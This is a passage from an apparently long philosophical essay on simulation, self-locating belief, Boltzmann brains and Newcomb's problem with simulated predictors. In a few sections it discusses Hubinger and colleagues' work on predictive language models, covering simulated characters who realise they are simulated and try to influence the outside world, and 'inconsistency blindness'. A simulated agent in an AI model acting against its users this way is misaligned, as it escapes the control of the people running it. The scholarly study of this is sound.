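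Once your experiences follow μ, you can predict them by pretending to be part of a computation that generates μ. This computation starts in a simple state, develops according to simple rules and contains a lot besides you, much like a universe that began with a Big Bang. For Müller, an external world is just this sort of useful approximate description. The theorem doesn't guarantee that you will get such a world. It gives a minimum chance that your experiences will settle on any given computable rule, but Müller doesn't know whether they are certain to settle on one.

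Müller keeps only the predictions that are the same for every universal machine. This avoids an arbitrary choice of machine, but it also removes most short-term predictions, because you can find a machine that gives the next bit almost any probability you like. Müller accepts that nature may not fix exact probabilities, but that doesn't much help the patient, who wants to know what will happen when she closes her eyes.

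The bit model also makes forgetting impossible, since each string contains all the earlier ones. Müller calls this unrealistic and is working on a replacement.

### Probabilistic changelings

Suppose you are watching a simulated woman called Charlie. The program assigns a probability to her seeing the sun rise tomorrow. The second postulate also assigns a probability to somebody in Charlie's self state seeing it rise. If these probabilities match, what you see on the screen is a good guide to what Charlie will experience.

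Müller argues that the two sets of probabilities normally agree, for simulated people and for your friends. A friend's brain contains so much information about the world that a good method of induction could work out the relevant laws from it. In the bit model, Müller proves that the two sets converge if the friend keeps learning forever and never forgets anything.

But they can also differ. In Müller's example, Charlie lives in a simulated world with simple laws until you place a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house. The program now makes it very likely that the woman on your screen will be astonished. But you haven't changed Charlie's present state, and nothing in that state suggests that a rabbit is coming. According to the second postulate, someone in that state will probably go on living an ordinary life. The woman who meets the rabbit is a "probabilistic changeling". She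 remembers Charlie's life and may be just as conscious as Charlie, but what happens to her was very unlikely to happen to someone in Charlie's state.

A changeling can also arise without any interference if her self state is too simple. If describing that state takes far fewer bits than describing the laws of her world and where to find her in it, the state contains too little information to infer those laws by induction. Her own chances may then be quite different from the program's.

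People in crude simulations may often be changelings. Suppose that the historian never modelled the harbour after noon, so the sea disappears at noon in every run. Until then, a simulated Ada sees an ordinary sea. If, on the chosen machine, a program that includes the disappearance is 20 bits longer than one in which the sea remains, she has only about a one in a million chance of experiencing it. Yet the historian is certain to see the woman on his screen looking at an empty harbour.

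If the sea had also disappeared at noon on each of the previous ten days, her memories would contain the pattern, and induction would predict another disappearance. The same might be true if she had read that the historian's programs tend to fail at noon. So a simulated Ada can live in a very crude world without being a changeling, as long as her self state contains enough evidence of that world's faults.

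### Boltzmann brains

Müller uses the same reasoning to argue that you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many of them there are. Suppose that Bob lives on a planet, and that random fluctuations elsewhere in the universe have produced 10^90 brains in exactly his state. Almost all of them are about to have a strange, disordered experience. If Bob bases his expectations on counting these brains, he should expect to have one too.

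Müller replies that it makes no sense for Bob to ask which of these brains he is, because Bob is his self state and all the brains share it. Bob can ask what he will experience next, and induction predicts more ordinary life because his memories are full of the regularities of life on a planet.

On Müller's account, the number of brains doesn't matter, even though each offers another way to specify Bob's state. He considers two kinds of program that could find a Boltzmann brain. One searches the universe by a simple rule and reads off whatever fluctuations it finds. This program is short, but it has almost no chance of finding Bob's memories. The other searches for those memories, so it has to contain a complete description of them, which makes it very long. A program that finds Bob on his planet avoids both problems, because the planet's history explains why he has these memories.

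The argument requires Bob's memories to be rich and orderly enough for an ordinary history to be their simplest explanation. It also requires the second postulate. Without it, the argument shows only that a good reasoner in Bob's position would predict an ordinary future, not that Bob will have one. If the postulate is true, someone who believes in a cosmology full of Boltzmann brains doesn't have to conclude that she is probably hallucinating. But she also can't use her orderly experiences as evidence against such a cosmology.

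Müller rejects the last step of the simulation argument for similar reasons. He argues that even if most people like you are simulated, you shouldn't expect the moon to be replaced by a laughing face that tells you so, though he says this prediction still needs a rigorous proof. He doesn't conclude that you are probably unsimulated, because he thinks there is no real difference between living in an ordinary world and living in a perfect, isolated simulation of it.

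### Switching off a simulation

Algorithmic idealism also implies that switching off an isolated simulation doesn't generally end the lives of the people in it. Suppose you switch off Charlie's world before any rabbit appears. Her last self state is the same as if you had let the program run. Her simulated world is still the best explanation of that state, so by the second postulate she will probably go on experiencing that world. Müller compares the simulation to a film rather than a zoo, since destroying a film doesn't hurt its characters.

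This conclusion depends on three assumptions. Charlie's state has to be complex enough that the laws of her world can be inferred from it by induction. Her experiences have to be able to continue without a physical computer producing them, which many functionalists would deny. And there always has to be another self state that she will be in next, which is the second postulate. This rules out by assumption that her experiences stop, so the argument gives no independent reason to reject the view that switching off the program kills her.

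The simulation also has to be closed, meaning that no information enters it from outside while it runs. If you talk to Charlie or keep changing her surroundings, your world eventually becomes part of the simplest explanation of her experiences, and what you do can then affect her. Müller concludes that torturing someone does harm in an open simulation but not in a closed one. Relying on the claim about closed simulations would be reckless, because if the theory is wrong, the person inside suffers there too.

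The theory would also be hard to disprove, since nobody outside the simulation can observe what happens to Charlie after the program stops. Müller hopes to test it indirectly. If it made successful predictions in ordinary physics, we would have more reason to trust it about simulations. However, the theory is designed to agree with ordinary physics, and a rival theory that agreed equally well could still imply that Charlie's experiences end. Müller also hopes a better version will predict some distinctive features of quantum theory. That would be more impressive, but it still might not settle what happens to Charlie.

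The historian's program is a difficult case because, even if he never interferes with it once it is running, he built it from 300 letters by the real Ada. The simplest explanation of a simulated Ada's memories might be that a real woman wrote letters and a historian used them to build a model. If so, his world is already part of what best predicts her experiences, and Müller's argument gives him little reason to think that switching off the program would leave her unaffected.

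## Signs from inside that a world is approximate

If a simulated Ada looks out at noon and the harbour has no sea in it, she has good evidence that something is wrong with her world. Most signs would be less obvious, and seeing nothing odd can be evidence too. Bayes' rule covers both cases, and it is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the sign = odds before × P(sign | simulated) / P(sign | not simulated)

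The fraction on the right is the Bayes factor. Even a very strange sign raises the odds that you are simulated only if simulated people are more likely than real people to see it.

Suppose 90% of simulations would show their inhabitants a noticeable flaw by noon, and the real world never would. Ada reaches noon without noticing one. The probability of this is 0.1 if she is simulated and 1 if she isn't, so the odds that she is simulated fall to a tenth of what they were. If they started at 1,000 to 1, they are now 100 to 1, and she is still almost certainly simulated. If they started at 9 to 1, they are now 0.9 to 1, and her credence has dropped from 90% to about 47%.

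Real people also see apparent flaws, since they misplace keys and misremember conversations. Suppose they see one on 5% of mornings. An uneventful morning then multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.95, which is still about a tenth, and an apparent flaw multiplies them by 0.9/0.05, or 18.

Ada can't simply divide by ten again the next day. The simulations that got through one morning without a flaw may be the well-made ones, which would probably get through the next morning too.

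### Flaws and missing detail

The 90% is invented, and the real figure is hard to know. Schwarz argues that most programs that simulate a life would produce poorer and more chaotic experiences than ours, so rich and coherent experience is evidence against being simulated. To the objection that people who run simulations would want them to be coherent, he replies that we aren't entitled to assume anything about their aims, or even that anyone is running the simulations. That reply is fair for simulations in general, but it doesn't apply to Ada, because she knows who would be simulating her and that he would want her morning to be believable.

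Too much detail might also be evidence against being simulated. In the forum thread *[Paper] On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, one commenter argued that our universe takes far more computation than it needs to. Somebody interested only in people could leave out relativity and quantum mechanics without changing most of human history. Others doubted this, because chemistry and electricity depend on quantum mechanics. A simulator could instead keep the physics but compute it in detail only where something of interest depends on it, such as inside a particle accelerator. The universe would then seem to its inhabitants to need much more computation than it actually used.

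A simulator may find it hard to work out in advance where the detail matters, since a tiny disturbance can eventually change the weather. As a test, one commenter proposed building a system whose behaviour is very hard to compute but easy to check, then making it harder and harder to compute. If it always behaved correctly, you could rule out simulators with modest computers, but not those with enormous ones or those who tampered with your memory of the results.

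People who notice a flaw in a simulated world might decide that they dreamt it, so the simulator may not need to tamper with their memories. The program could also stop them from noticing the flaw. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses this possibility, which it calls "inconsistency blindness", for AI systems that predict what people would write or do. Such a model determines its simulated people's thoughts as well as their surroundings, so it could produce people who overlook every inconsistency.

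An uneventful morning is weaker evidence against being simulated if some simulations keep their inhabitants from noticing flaws. Suppose half the simulations that would otherwise show a flaw do this. The probability that a simulated Ada notices nothing is then 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, so an uneventful morning lowers the odds that she is simulated only to about half of what they were. If every simulation hid its flaws, an uneventful morning would leave the odds unchanged.

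But blindness could also make a simulation less accurate, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, so a model built for accuracy might not use it. The real Ada would have remarked on an empty harbour, and a simulated Ada who couldn't notice one might also miss something in her brother's letter.

Hubinger and colleagues think simulated people would stop being good predictions of what real people would do if they got direct evidence of being simulated that real people lack, and acted on it by trying to influence the world outside. Hubinger and colleagues don't consider the belief itself a problem, since some real people also believe they are simulated.

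### Traces of a grid

A simulation without obvious flaws could still leave traces in its physics. Physicists already simulate the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points. The simulated regions are only a few femtometres across, and a proton is roughly one or two femtometres wide. *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (Beane, Davoudi and Savage, 2012) examines what we would observe if our universe were a simulation of this kind, assuming a cubic grid and the simplest of the current methods.

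Moving along the edges of a cubic grid is different from moving diagonally. The difference is negligible for slow particles, but for a particle with enough energy, the relation between energy and momentum depends on the direction of travel. The grid also sets a maximum energy, which is higher for finer grids.

The best place to look is therefore among cosmic rays, the most energetic particles that reach Earth. Physicists expect few of them above a certain energy, because protons that fast lose energy when they collide with the faint microwave radiation that fills space. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of technology in the universe, puts this limit at about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts, while Beane and colleagues used about 6 × 10²⁰. The number of cosmic rays observed does decline at roughly these energies, so the grid must be fine enough for particles to reach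 them. Beane and colleagues estimate that its points are at most 10⁻¹² femtometres apart, or roughly a trillionth of the width of a proton. Their other tests, such as one based on the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, gave limits at least 100 times weaker.

If the spacing were close to this maximum, the grid would help limit the energies of cosmic rays, and the directions of the most energetic ones would form a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. With a much finer grid, the collisions would stop the rays before they reached energies at which the grid mattered. So if no pattern appears, we can conclude only that any such grid is finely spaced. Beane and colleagues also doubt that any but the earliest simulations of a universe would use the crude method they assumed, since physicists already have better methods that hide many of a grid's effects.

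Finding a cubic pattern wouldn't prove that we are simulated, because real space might also be a grid. The Bayes factor depends on the unknown probability that it is.

The test also works only on simulations that compute the physics from the bottom up, and the historian's program simulates no particles. If he used it to simulate a physicist, the program would make up her cosmic-ray data to resemble the data in real journals.

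### Situations that are modelled more often than lived

Even a perfectly consistent world can contain a clue that it is simulated, if its inhabitant is in a situation that hardly ever occurs outside simulations. Hubinger and colleagues consider running a company by having a language model simulate an interview with a successful chief executive, such as Bill Gates. The simulated Gates might realise from the questions that somebody was using his answers to run a company, and conclude that he was in a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues don't know how he would react. They suggest simulating situations that could plausibly occur in the real world, which would give him less reason to be suspicious.

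Suppose that one real executive in 10,000 ever gets questions like these, compared with one simulated executive in 100. Getting them then raises the odds that he is simulated by a factor of 100. If those odds started at 1 to 1,000, they are now 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If he also sees no flaws, and flaws are as common as in Ada's case, the odds fall to 1 to 100. This assumes that the two signs are independent.

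Ada has to be careful not to count the same evidence twice. The historian simulates only the morning of the letter, so that morning makes up a much larger share of simulated mornings than of lived ones. But if Ada got her odds of 1,000 to 1 by counting the women who open the letter, she has already taken that difference into account.

If being in an interesting situation raises the odds, having a dull life might lower them. Thomas thinks guesses about which lives interest simulators are weak evidence at best, and adds that anyone who simulated a whole world for the sake of its famous people would simulate their dull neighbours too. This last point doesn't apply to programs like the historian's, which simulates one woman in detail and gives her neighbours a few stock remarks.

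Some situations are more likely in a real world than in a simulated one. In Thomas's example, people in the real world run 100 simulated worlds, and each of those contains 100 more, which contain none. That makes 10,100 simulated worlds and one real one, but only 100 of the simulated worlds contain simulations. If you know all this and give each world equal weight, then when you discover a laboratory running simulations, the odds that you are simulated fall from 10,100:1 to 100:1.

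In a discussion of *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a post about controlling what such models predict, one participant argued that a model would rarely produce simulated people who notice flaws in their world. To predict that someone notices a flaw, the model has to represent the flaw, and by then a consistent world would be a better prediction. Another participant came to accept this, but still expected simulated people to become suspicious if the user had asked for a very improbable world.

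The behaviour of GPT-3, an early language model, suggests that flaws can matter too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, its characters sometimes began to suspect they were in a dream or a simulation, most often after the model made a mistake. In one example, a character in a Victorian story takes out a cell phone. GPT-3 wrote one piece of text at a time and couldn't go back to delete the phone, so it continued with text that would explain it, such as characters discussing whether their world was real. The argument that a model would remove the flaw therefore seems strongest for programs that can revise their earlier output.

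GPT-3 sometimes even got the explanation right. Its training data included discussions of an earlier model that repeated phrases over and over, so when GPT-3 did the same, it might add that the text came from a language model. These are anecdotes, and janus often chose the best of several continuations, so they don't show how common such suspicions are. Hubinger and colleagues list it as an open question whether models predict that people know they are being predicted, and whether this becomes more likely as the situation becomes less realistic.

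### Birch's objection

All of these calculations need starting odds, which depend on how many simulations there are. Ada has read about the historian's project, so she believes that he made 1,000 runs. But if she is simulated, his program produced whatever she read.

Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, argues that Bostrom's simulation argument requires him to trust some of your evidence and doubt the rest without a good reason. Bostrom first uses scientific evidence to argue that future computers could run enormous numbers of simulated people. He then applies an indifference principle, which requires that you have no evidence about whether you are one of them. But if you have no evidence that your own hands are physical, it is hard to see how you could have good evidence about the limits of physical computers.

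Birch argues that real computers might be less powerful than the ones we see. A simulated computer has to run on a real one that is at least as powerful, but a simulator wouldn't have to build a powerful computer inside the simulation. Giving one person the experience of reading about one would be enough, and this might take very little computing power.

A better reply uses Elga's case of Dr. Evil. He and his duplicate live in the same world and have the same beliefs about it, so he can doubt which of them he is without doubting what the world is like. Birch accepts that the reply could work for exact copies. But if you know that your duplicate's experiences match yours except for the colour of bananas, and you aren't sure which of you is the original, you can't be sure what colour bananas really are.

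Near-copies may differ from their originals in many such ways. The simulation argument could survive these differences if simulated people had equally accurate information about computing, but Birch sees no reason to expect simulators to provide it. Ada's historian tells every simulated woman the truth about his project, but Ada can't use this to answer Birch unless her reason for believing him is one the program couldn't have made up.

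In *[Paper] On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, and a commenter called Benja gave a different reply. If you aren't simulated, your evidence about computers is good and the simulation argument works. If your evidence is bad because you are simulated, then you are simulated anyway. Birch, who joined the discussion, objected that assuming your evidence is accurate makes it less likely that you are simulated. Suppose 99 of every 100 people are simulated, and only the real person and one simulated person have accurate information about that proportion. Someone who learned that her information was accurate should then be 50% confident that she was simulated, not 99%.

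Benja also proved that the indifference principle Birch was willing to grant implies a principle that Birch's paper rejects. Birch admitted the mistake and added a condition about the accuracy of the evidence. Benja replied that this amounts to rejecting the indifference principle, and that to do so Birch needs to identify something that we observe but almost no simulated people would. In the example of the 100 people, the 99% figure would qualify if the misinformed people all see a different figure. So the dispute is partly about how often simulators would mislead people about computing, and neither side has much evidence about that.

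Thomas avoids relying on evidence that might come from inside a simulation. In the version of his argument published in 2024, he asks how many simulated people you should expect there to be for each real one *if you are not simulated*. On that assumption, you gathered your scientific evidence in the real world, so it is relevant to the question.

Suppose Ada thinks that, if she is real, there is a 10% chance that someone will simulate her 100 times and a 90% chance that nobody will. The possibility that she is real has a total weight of 1, made up of 0.9 for the case where nobody simulates her and 0.1 for the case where somebody does. In the second case, there are 100 simulated Adas for the one real Ada, so the possibility that she is one of them has a weight of 0.1 × 100 = 10. The odds that she is simulated are therefore 10 to 1. Other ways she could be simulated, such as in a world whose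 computers are nothing like the ones she has read about, can only raise these odds.

This seems to be the best of the replies, because it doesn't require Ada to trust what she has read about the project if she is simulated. But it does require the rest of her evidence to be roughly as likely for simulated women as for the real one. Thomas gives the size of the universe as an example of evidence that might not meet this condition. We would ordinarily say we know that the universe is over ten billion years old and mostly lifeless, and few simulators would bother to simulate all of that. If your evidence includes the fact that the universe is vast, that fact counts strongly against your being simulated. If it includes only the fact that the universe looks vast, it hardly counts against it, because a simulator could produce that appearance with little computation.

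Thomas tentatively favours the view that, in this situation, we don't know that the universe is as vast as it looks. The argument gives this view some support. If the odds are 10 to 1 that you are simulated before you take the real size of the universe into account, and most simulated universes are small, then yours is probably small. It is then hard to claim to know that it is vast, because the rest of your evidence makes that improbable.

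## Deciding when you may be the predictor's simulation

In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory (CDT) usually recommends taking both boxes because the predictor has already filled them. But if the predictor makes its forecast by simulating you, you may not be able to tell whether you are the simulation. If you are, the predictor hasn't filled the opaque box yet, and it will put in the million only if you choose that box alone.

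Aaronson's 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* described the idea that you may be the predictor's simulation, and another blogger described it a month later. Neal had written a paper on it about twenty years earlier, which the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected, and he published a short version in 2006. He thought philosophers had overlooked how the predictor could be so accurate. Almost any memory could affect your choice. For example, you might take one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. To predict choices like this, the predictor would apparently have to measure people's brains in detail and simulate what they will do. If functionalism is true, the simulation is conscious, and you can't tell whether you are the simulation.

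This also changes a well-known argument of Nozick's for taking both boxes. In it, a friend of yours can see into the opaque box. Whether it is full or empty, she would want you to take both boxes, so you should, even though she can't tell you to. Neal replies that if you are simulated, your friend may not be there, and that if she is there and understands the situation, she will want you to take one box.

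One of Aaronson's readers objected that a predictor might not need to emulate you completely. In 2026, Neal considered both possibilities in detail and concluded that the right choice depends on how the predictor works.

### One simulation

In the first version, the predictor examines you in one room, then simulates at high speed how you will deliberate in a second room. It fills the boxes before the real participant enters that room. You seem to be in the second room now, and your credence that you are the simulation is 1/2. Neal assumes that you want the real participant to get the money whether or not you are the simulation. The table shows what the real participant receives.

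| | You are real; the simulation took one box | You are real; the simulation took both | You are simulated; the real participant takes one box | You are simulated; the real participant takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

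If you are real, taking one box costs $1,000 whatever the simulation did. If you are simulated, it gains the real participant $1,000,000 whatever that person does next. So if your credence that you are simulated is s, CDT values taking one box instead of two at

s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

With s = 1/2, this is $499,500 in favour of taking one box. The two choices are equally good when s × 1,000,000 = (1 − s) × 1,000, which gives s = 1,000/1,001,000 = 1/1001. CDT therefore recommends taking one box if you think there is at least a 0.1% chance that you are the simulation.

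The threshold is so low that many disputes about how to divide your credence don't affect the decision. A tenfold bias against being deceived would lower your credence from 1/2 to 1/11, and taking one box would still have an expected advantage of $90,000. The simulation doesn't have to be very good either. Suppose you know that the real participant has exactly your evidence, and the simulation has a probability m of having it too. With thirding, your credence that you are simulated is m/(1 + m), which exceeds 1/1001 as long as m is more than 1 in 1,000. With halving it is m/2, so m has to be more than about 1 in 500.

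The threshold is low because the payoffs are so unequal. If the transparent box held $100,000 instead of $1,000, you would need a credence of at least 1/11.

EDT also recommends taking one box, by a margin of $999,000 × R, where R is the probability that the other version of you chooses as you do. For a nearly perfect simulation, this margin is about twice CDT's. Neal explains that CDT counts only the effect of your own choice, while EDT also counts your choice as evidence that the other version takes one box. If R is 1/2, your choice is no evidence about the other version's choice, and the two margins are equal.

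### A predictor that only knows your type

A predictor can also do fairly well without simulating anybody. Neal describes one that sorts people into categories using facts such as their birthplace, their brain size and whether they have taken a philosophy course. It predicts each person's choice from how often people in the same category have taken one box.

Suppose 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to one in which 55% do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of people in the larger one. It is then right about 77% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two. That is easily accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box, unless you know your category and how the predictor treats it. In that case you would already know the odds that the box was full,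 your choice would tell you nothing more about them, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes.

In this version, the predictor uses a table of frequencies, which has no point of view, so you can't be the predictor's simulation. You can therefore be sure that the predictor has already filled the boxes, and CDT recommends taking both. Neal thinks CDT is right and defends it through a series of simpler cases.

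In the first, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking is harmless. Most people agree that you should smoke if you enjoy it, even though smokers get cancer more often. In the second, everyone wants to smoke, and the lesion affects how people make decisions instead of what they want. Neal argues that you should still smoke, because smoking doesn't give you the lesion.

In the third case, the predictor makes one forecast for everybody. It puts $1 million in every participant's opaque box if most of the population would take one box, and otherwise leaves every opaque box empty. You know that the proportion of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but not which. If you think you are typical, taking one box is evidence that the proportion is 80%, so EDT recommends it. But all the opaque boxes have the same contents, so people who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more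 than people who take one.

This is a good answer to the complaint that two-boxers end up poorer, but only in the third case. When the predictor makes different forecasts for different categories, one-boxers do end up richer on average, so Neal relies on a further argument. Many things might link your choice to the forecast, such as your religion, your relatives or the books you grew up with. If you knew exactly what the link was, you should clearly take both boxes. Since this is true whatever the link is, you should take both even without knowing it.

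The philosopher Arif Ahmed rejects this step. He argues that someone who knows the link faces a different problem, because her choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box. Neal answers with the second smoking case. Under EDT, you should apparently pay for a test that shows whether you have the lesion, and then smoke whatever the result. Paying for information that won't change what you do seems irrational, and this is probably Neal's best argument against EDT here. It won't persuade someone who, like Ahmed, accepts that the right choice can change once you learn the result.

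### Between a category and a copy

A predictor could start with categories and keep adding detail. Twenty yes-or-no facts define more than a million categories, and statistical methods can still work if the facts combine in fairly simple ways. But if the predictor records the strength of each connection in your brain, no earlier participant will resemble you closely enough to help much. It then has to use general knowledge of brains to calculate what yours will do, and at some point this calculation may become a simulation with a point of view.

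Neal thinks we understand consciousness too poorly to say whether there is anything between sorting people into categories and running a conscious simulation, such as a more accurate model that still isn't conscious. If there is, you couldn't be that model, so CDT would recommend taking both boxes. CDT's advice would be hardest to accept in this case, because the model might reproduce your reasoning almost step by step and its output would nearly always match your choice.

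He also considers a conscious simulation so crude that it notices it is a simulation. It should take one box, and the real participant, who notices nothing wrong, should take both. The predictor would then often be wrong. But this advice is right only if the simulation is almost certain to notice. Suppose 90% of such simulations would notice a flaw, and the real participant never would. If you notice nothing, your credence that you are simulated falls from 1/2 to 1/11, which is still far above the threshold of 1/1001. You should take both boxes only if more than 99.9% of simulations would notice a flaw.

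Neal doubts that a simulation could be good enough to leave you unsure whether you are the simulation, yet predict your choice only 70% of the time. He may be right about Newcomb's problem, where many people have firm opinions, but his doubt is less plausible for closer decisions. About 65% of the historian's simulated Adas lend their brother the money. If the real Ada's choice is like a random draw from the same distribution, a single run matches it with probability 0.65² + 0.35², or about 54%. Yet every simulated Ada could be unable to tell that she isn't the real one, because she can have the same evidence as the real Ada until she chooses.

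For CDT, mistakes made after the simulation has run matter, but the simulation's accuracy doesn't, as long as you might be it. Neal suggested in 2006 that a careless assistant might sometimes fill the box wrongly. If this happens 30% of the time, choosing one box in the simulation raises the chance of a million from 30% to 70%, so the choice is worth $400,000 instead of $1,000,000. If your credence that you are the simulation is 1/2, the advantage of taking one box falls from $499,500 to $199,500.

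### Three noisy simulations

A predictor who can't simulate you perfectly might run several simulations with different random details. Neal works through a case with three, in which the predictor goes by what the majority do. Suppose that all four versions of you, including the real one, choose at random and take one box with probability p. The probability that at least two of the three simulations take one box is

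q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The real participant gets the million with probability q and the extra $1,000 with probability 1 − p, so the expected payoff is

u = $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p)

To find the best p, set the rate at which u changes with p to zero:

6,000,000 × p(1 − p) − 1,000 = 0

So p(1 − p) = 1/6000, and the solution with the highest payoff is p ≈ 0.99983, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. The expected payoff is then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if every version always took one box.

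The eight-cent gain comes from the majority rule. Taking both boxes once in 6,000 times earns the real participant about 17 cents on average. The million is lost only if at least two of the three simulations take both boxes, because a single one is outvoted. The chance of that is about 1 in 12 million, an average loss of about 8 cents.

The same probability looks right from the inside. You have a 1/4 chance of being real, in which case taking one box costs $1,000. You have a 3/4 chance of being a simulation, but then your choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The advantage of taking one box is therefore

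−(1/4) × $1,000 + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000

This is also zero when p(1 − p) = 1/6000, and one solution is p ≈ 0.99983. At a slightly higher p, taking both boxes would look better, and at a slightly lower p, taking one box would look better, so you would return to 0.99983.

The equation has another solution, at p ≈ 0.00017. If you think the other versions are even less likely than that to take one box, your vote almost certainly won't matter, and CDT recommends both boxes. If all four versions believed this, they would all follow CDT by taking both boxes, and the real one would get $1,000. So with three simulations, CDT's advice depends on what you expect the others to do, but it leads to this outcome only if you are almost certain that they will take both boxes.

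The size of the gain doesn't matter to Neal, because any gain counts against the view, which some people use to defend one-boxing, that you and your simulations are one person who must always make the same choice. If that were true, the only possible results would be $1,000,000 when everyone takes one box and $1,000 when everyone takes both, and no mixture of those could average $1,000,000.08. You can get the extra money only if one version sometimes takes both boxes while most of the simulations take one. The gain can also be larger. With $100,000 in the transparent box, the best p would be about 0.983, and randomising would gain about $843.

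This seems right about individual choices, but someone could still say that the four versions are one person choosing a single value of p. Neal's calculation does assume that you expect the others to use the same p as you. The case also requires the random choices to be independent. Three exact copies with the same inputs and no randomness would all do the same thing, so the predictor would gain nothing by running more than one.

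### What a simulation should care about

CDT recommends taking one box only if a simulated participant cares what the real one receives. The simulated participant can't spend the money itself, because the predictor will presumably shut the simulation down soon after the choice. If you would care only about yourself when simulated, your choice matters to you only if you are real, and CDT recommends taking both boxes.

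Neal finds such indifference to the real participant bizarre, since the simulation thinks almost exactly like that person and is never sure that it isn't that person. He even doubts that the indifference is coherent. Who you are changes from minute to minute, he argues, so if you cared only about yourself in this narrow sense, you wouldn't care about your future self either. But a selfish person can care about her future self because that person will remember and continue her life, whereas the real participant won't remember being the simulation. So it seems possible to care about your own future but not your original's.

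If your credence that you are the simulation is 1/2, though, CDT recommends one box as long as a simulated you would value the original's money at least a thousandth as much as the original does. Neal also pointed out in 2006 that you might already have planned to give the money to a good cause. Both versions of you would then want the same thing, whether or not they cared about each other.

The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, which makes the argument independently, concedes that the assumption of concern may fail. It suggests that someone designing an agent would still want to build in such concern. But this gives an existing selfish agent no reason to start caring about its original.

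### Whether the simulation is conscious, and whether this is still Newcomb's problem

If a simulation of you couldn't be conscious, Neal thinks you should treat it like a prediction from categories and take both boxes. But you don't have to be confident of functionalism to take one box. If you think there is a one in three chance that an otherwise perfect simulation would be conscious, your credence that you are simulated is 1/4 with thirding and 1/6 with halving, both far above the threshold.

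It may also be impossible to build such a simulation. Quantum mechanics rules out copying the exact state of a brain without disturbing it. Nobody knows whether coarser measurements would be enough to predict what someone will choose. Neal thinks they would probably be enough, in principle, to create a conscious near-copy.

Another objection is that the simulation changes the problem, because you no longer know that the predictor filled the boxes before you chose. Neal accepts that you could refuse to call this Newcomb's problem. But he thinks only simulation could make a predictor nearly perfect, so there could then be no Newcomb's problem with such a predictor. If you do call it that, CDT recommends taking one box. He concludes that in either case, nobody can use near-perfect prediction to show that CDT leaves you poor.

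In the comments on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, one reader objected that a theory that lets a choice affect an earlier prediction isn't CDT. Neal replied that no choice affects anything earlier, because the real and simulated participants are two people making separate decisions, and only the simulated one's decision comes before the prediction. He compared your uncertainty to knowing that you are descended from somebody famous without knowing whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild. His reply answers the objection about backward causation, but it also means that the argument can work only if you might be somebody whose choice affects the prediction.

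### Carlsmith's twins

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that uncertainty about who you are doesn't rescue CDT. He accepts that it can lead CDT to recommend taking one box if you care about your original. But he thinks that selfishness towards copies is consistent, and that a decision theory should say what selfish agents ought to do. In one of his examples, you are selfish, have a credence of 1/2 in being simulated, and are 99% confident that both versions will take both boxes. CDT then values taking one box at $5,000 and taking both at $5,500.

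In his main case, which has no predictor, you are an AI system running on deterministic software, and you want money only for yourself. Somebody makes a perfect copy of you, moves it far away and gives you both exactly the same inputs. Each of you can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for yourself. Because you both run the same program on the same inputs, you will certainly make the same choice, and any sentence you write on the whiteboard in your room will also appear on your copy's.

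Under CDT, you should take the thousand, because you can't affect what your twin does. In Newcomb's problem, the simulation's choice affects what the real participant gets, but here the only effect of sending the million on the sender is the loss of $1,000. That is true for both twins, so not knowing which one you are makes no difference. Both therefore take the thousand when they could each have had a million, which Carlsmith calls crazy.

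If the twins cared about each other as Neal expects a simulation to care about its original, CDT would tell each of them to send the million. The case therefore depends on the assumption that you can be selfish towards an exact copy of yourself. That assumption seems coherent, and if it is, Neal's argument about simulations doesn't help CDT here. He defends CDT's advice to two selfish embezzlers in a similar dilemma, but they are similar rather than identical, and either could choose differently.

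Carlsmith also doubts that people who favour one box do so because they might be simulated. He imagines practising Newcomb's problem with toy money. Whatever tricks you try, the opaque box is full whenever you take it alone and empty whenever you take both. He thinks that by the time you play for real money, you will feel that you can decide what is in the box, and you won't be wondering whether you are a simulation.

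He admits that this works best with a predictor who has a very detailed model of you. A predictor who used only categories, such as your birthplace and education, would soon fail, because those stay the same however often you change your mind. So a predictor who passed would probably be simulating you, as Neal would expect. Your experience of the practice rounds could then be what persuades you to take one box, even if CDT would justify the same choice by the chance that you are simulated.

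That justification isn't available if you know which twin you are. Carlsmith supposes that one twin wears a blue hat and the other a red one, or that somebody changed your twin's goals during the copying. In either case, you can be certain of this, but your choices may still be closely correlated. He thinks you should send the million if the correlation is strong enough, but under CDT you should still take the thousand.

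## When another's behaviour only partly depends on yours

Some agents fall between an exact copy of you and a stranger, such as Carlsmith's twin in the red hat, a near-copy that shares most of your habits, or a predictor who is often wrong. Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT could handle all such cases if you gave some credence to being the other party. They look for self-locating beliefs under which CDT recommends the ex ante optimal policy, the one you would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

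### A predictor who is right three times in four

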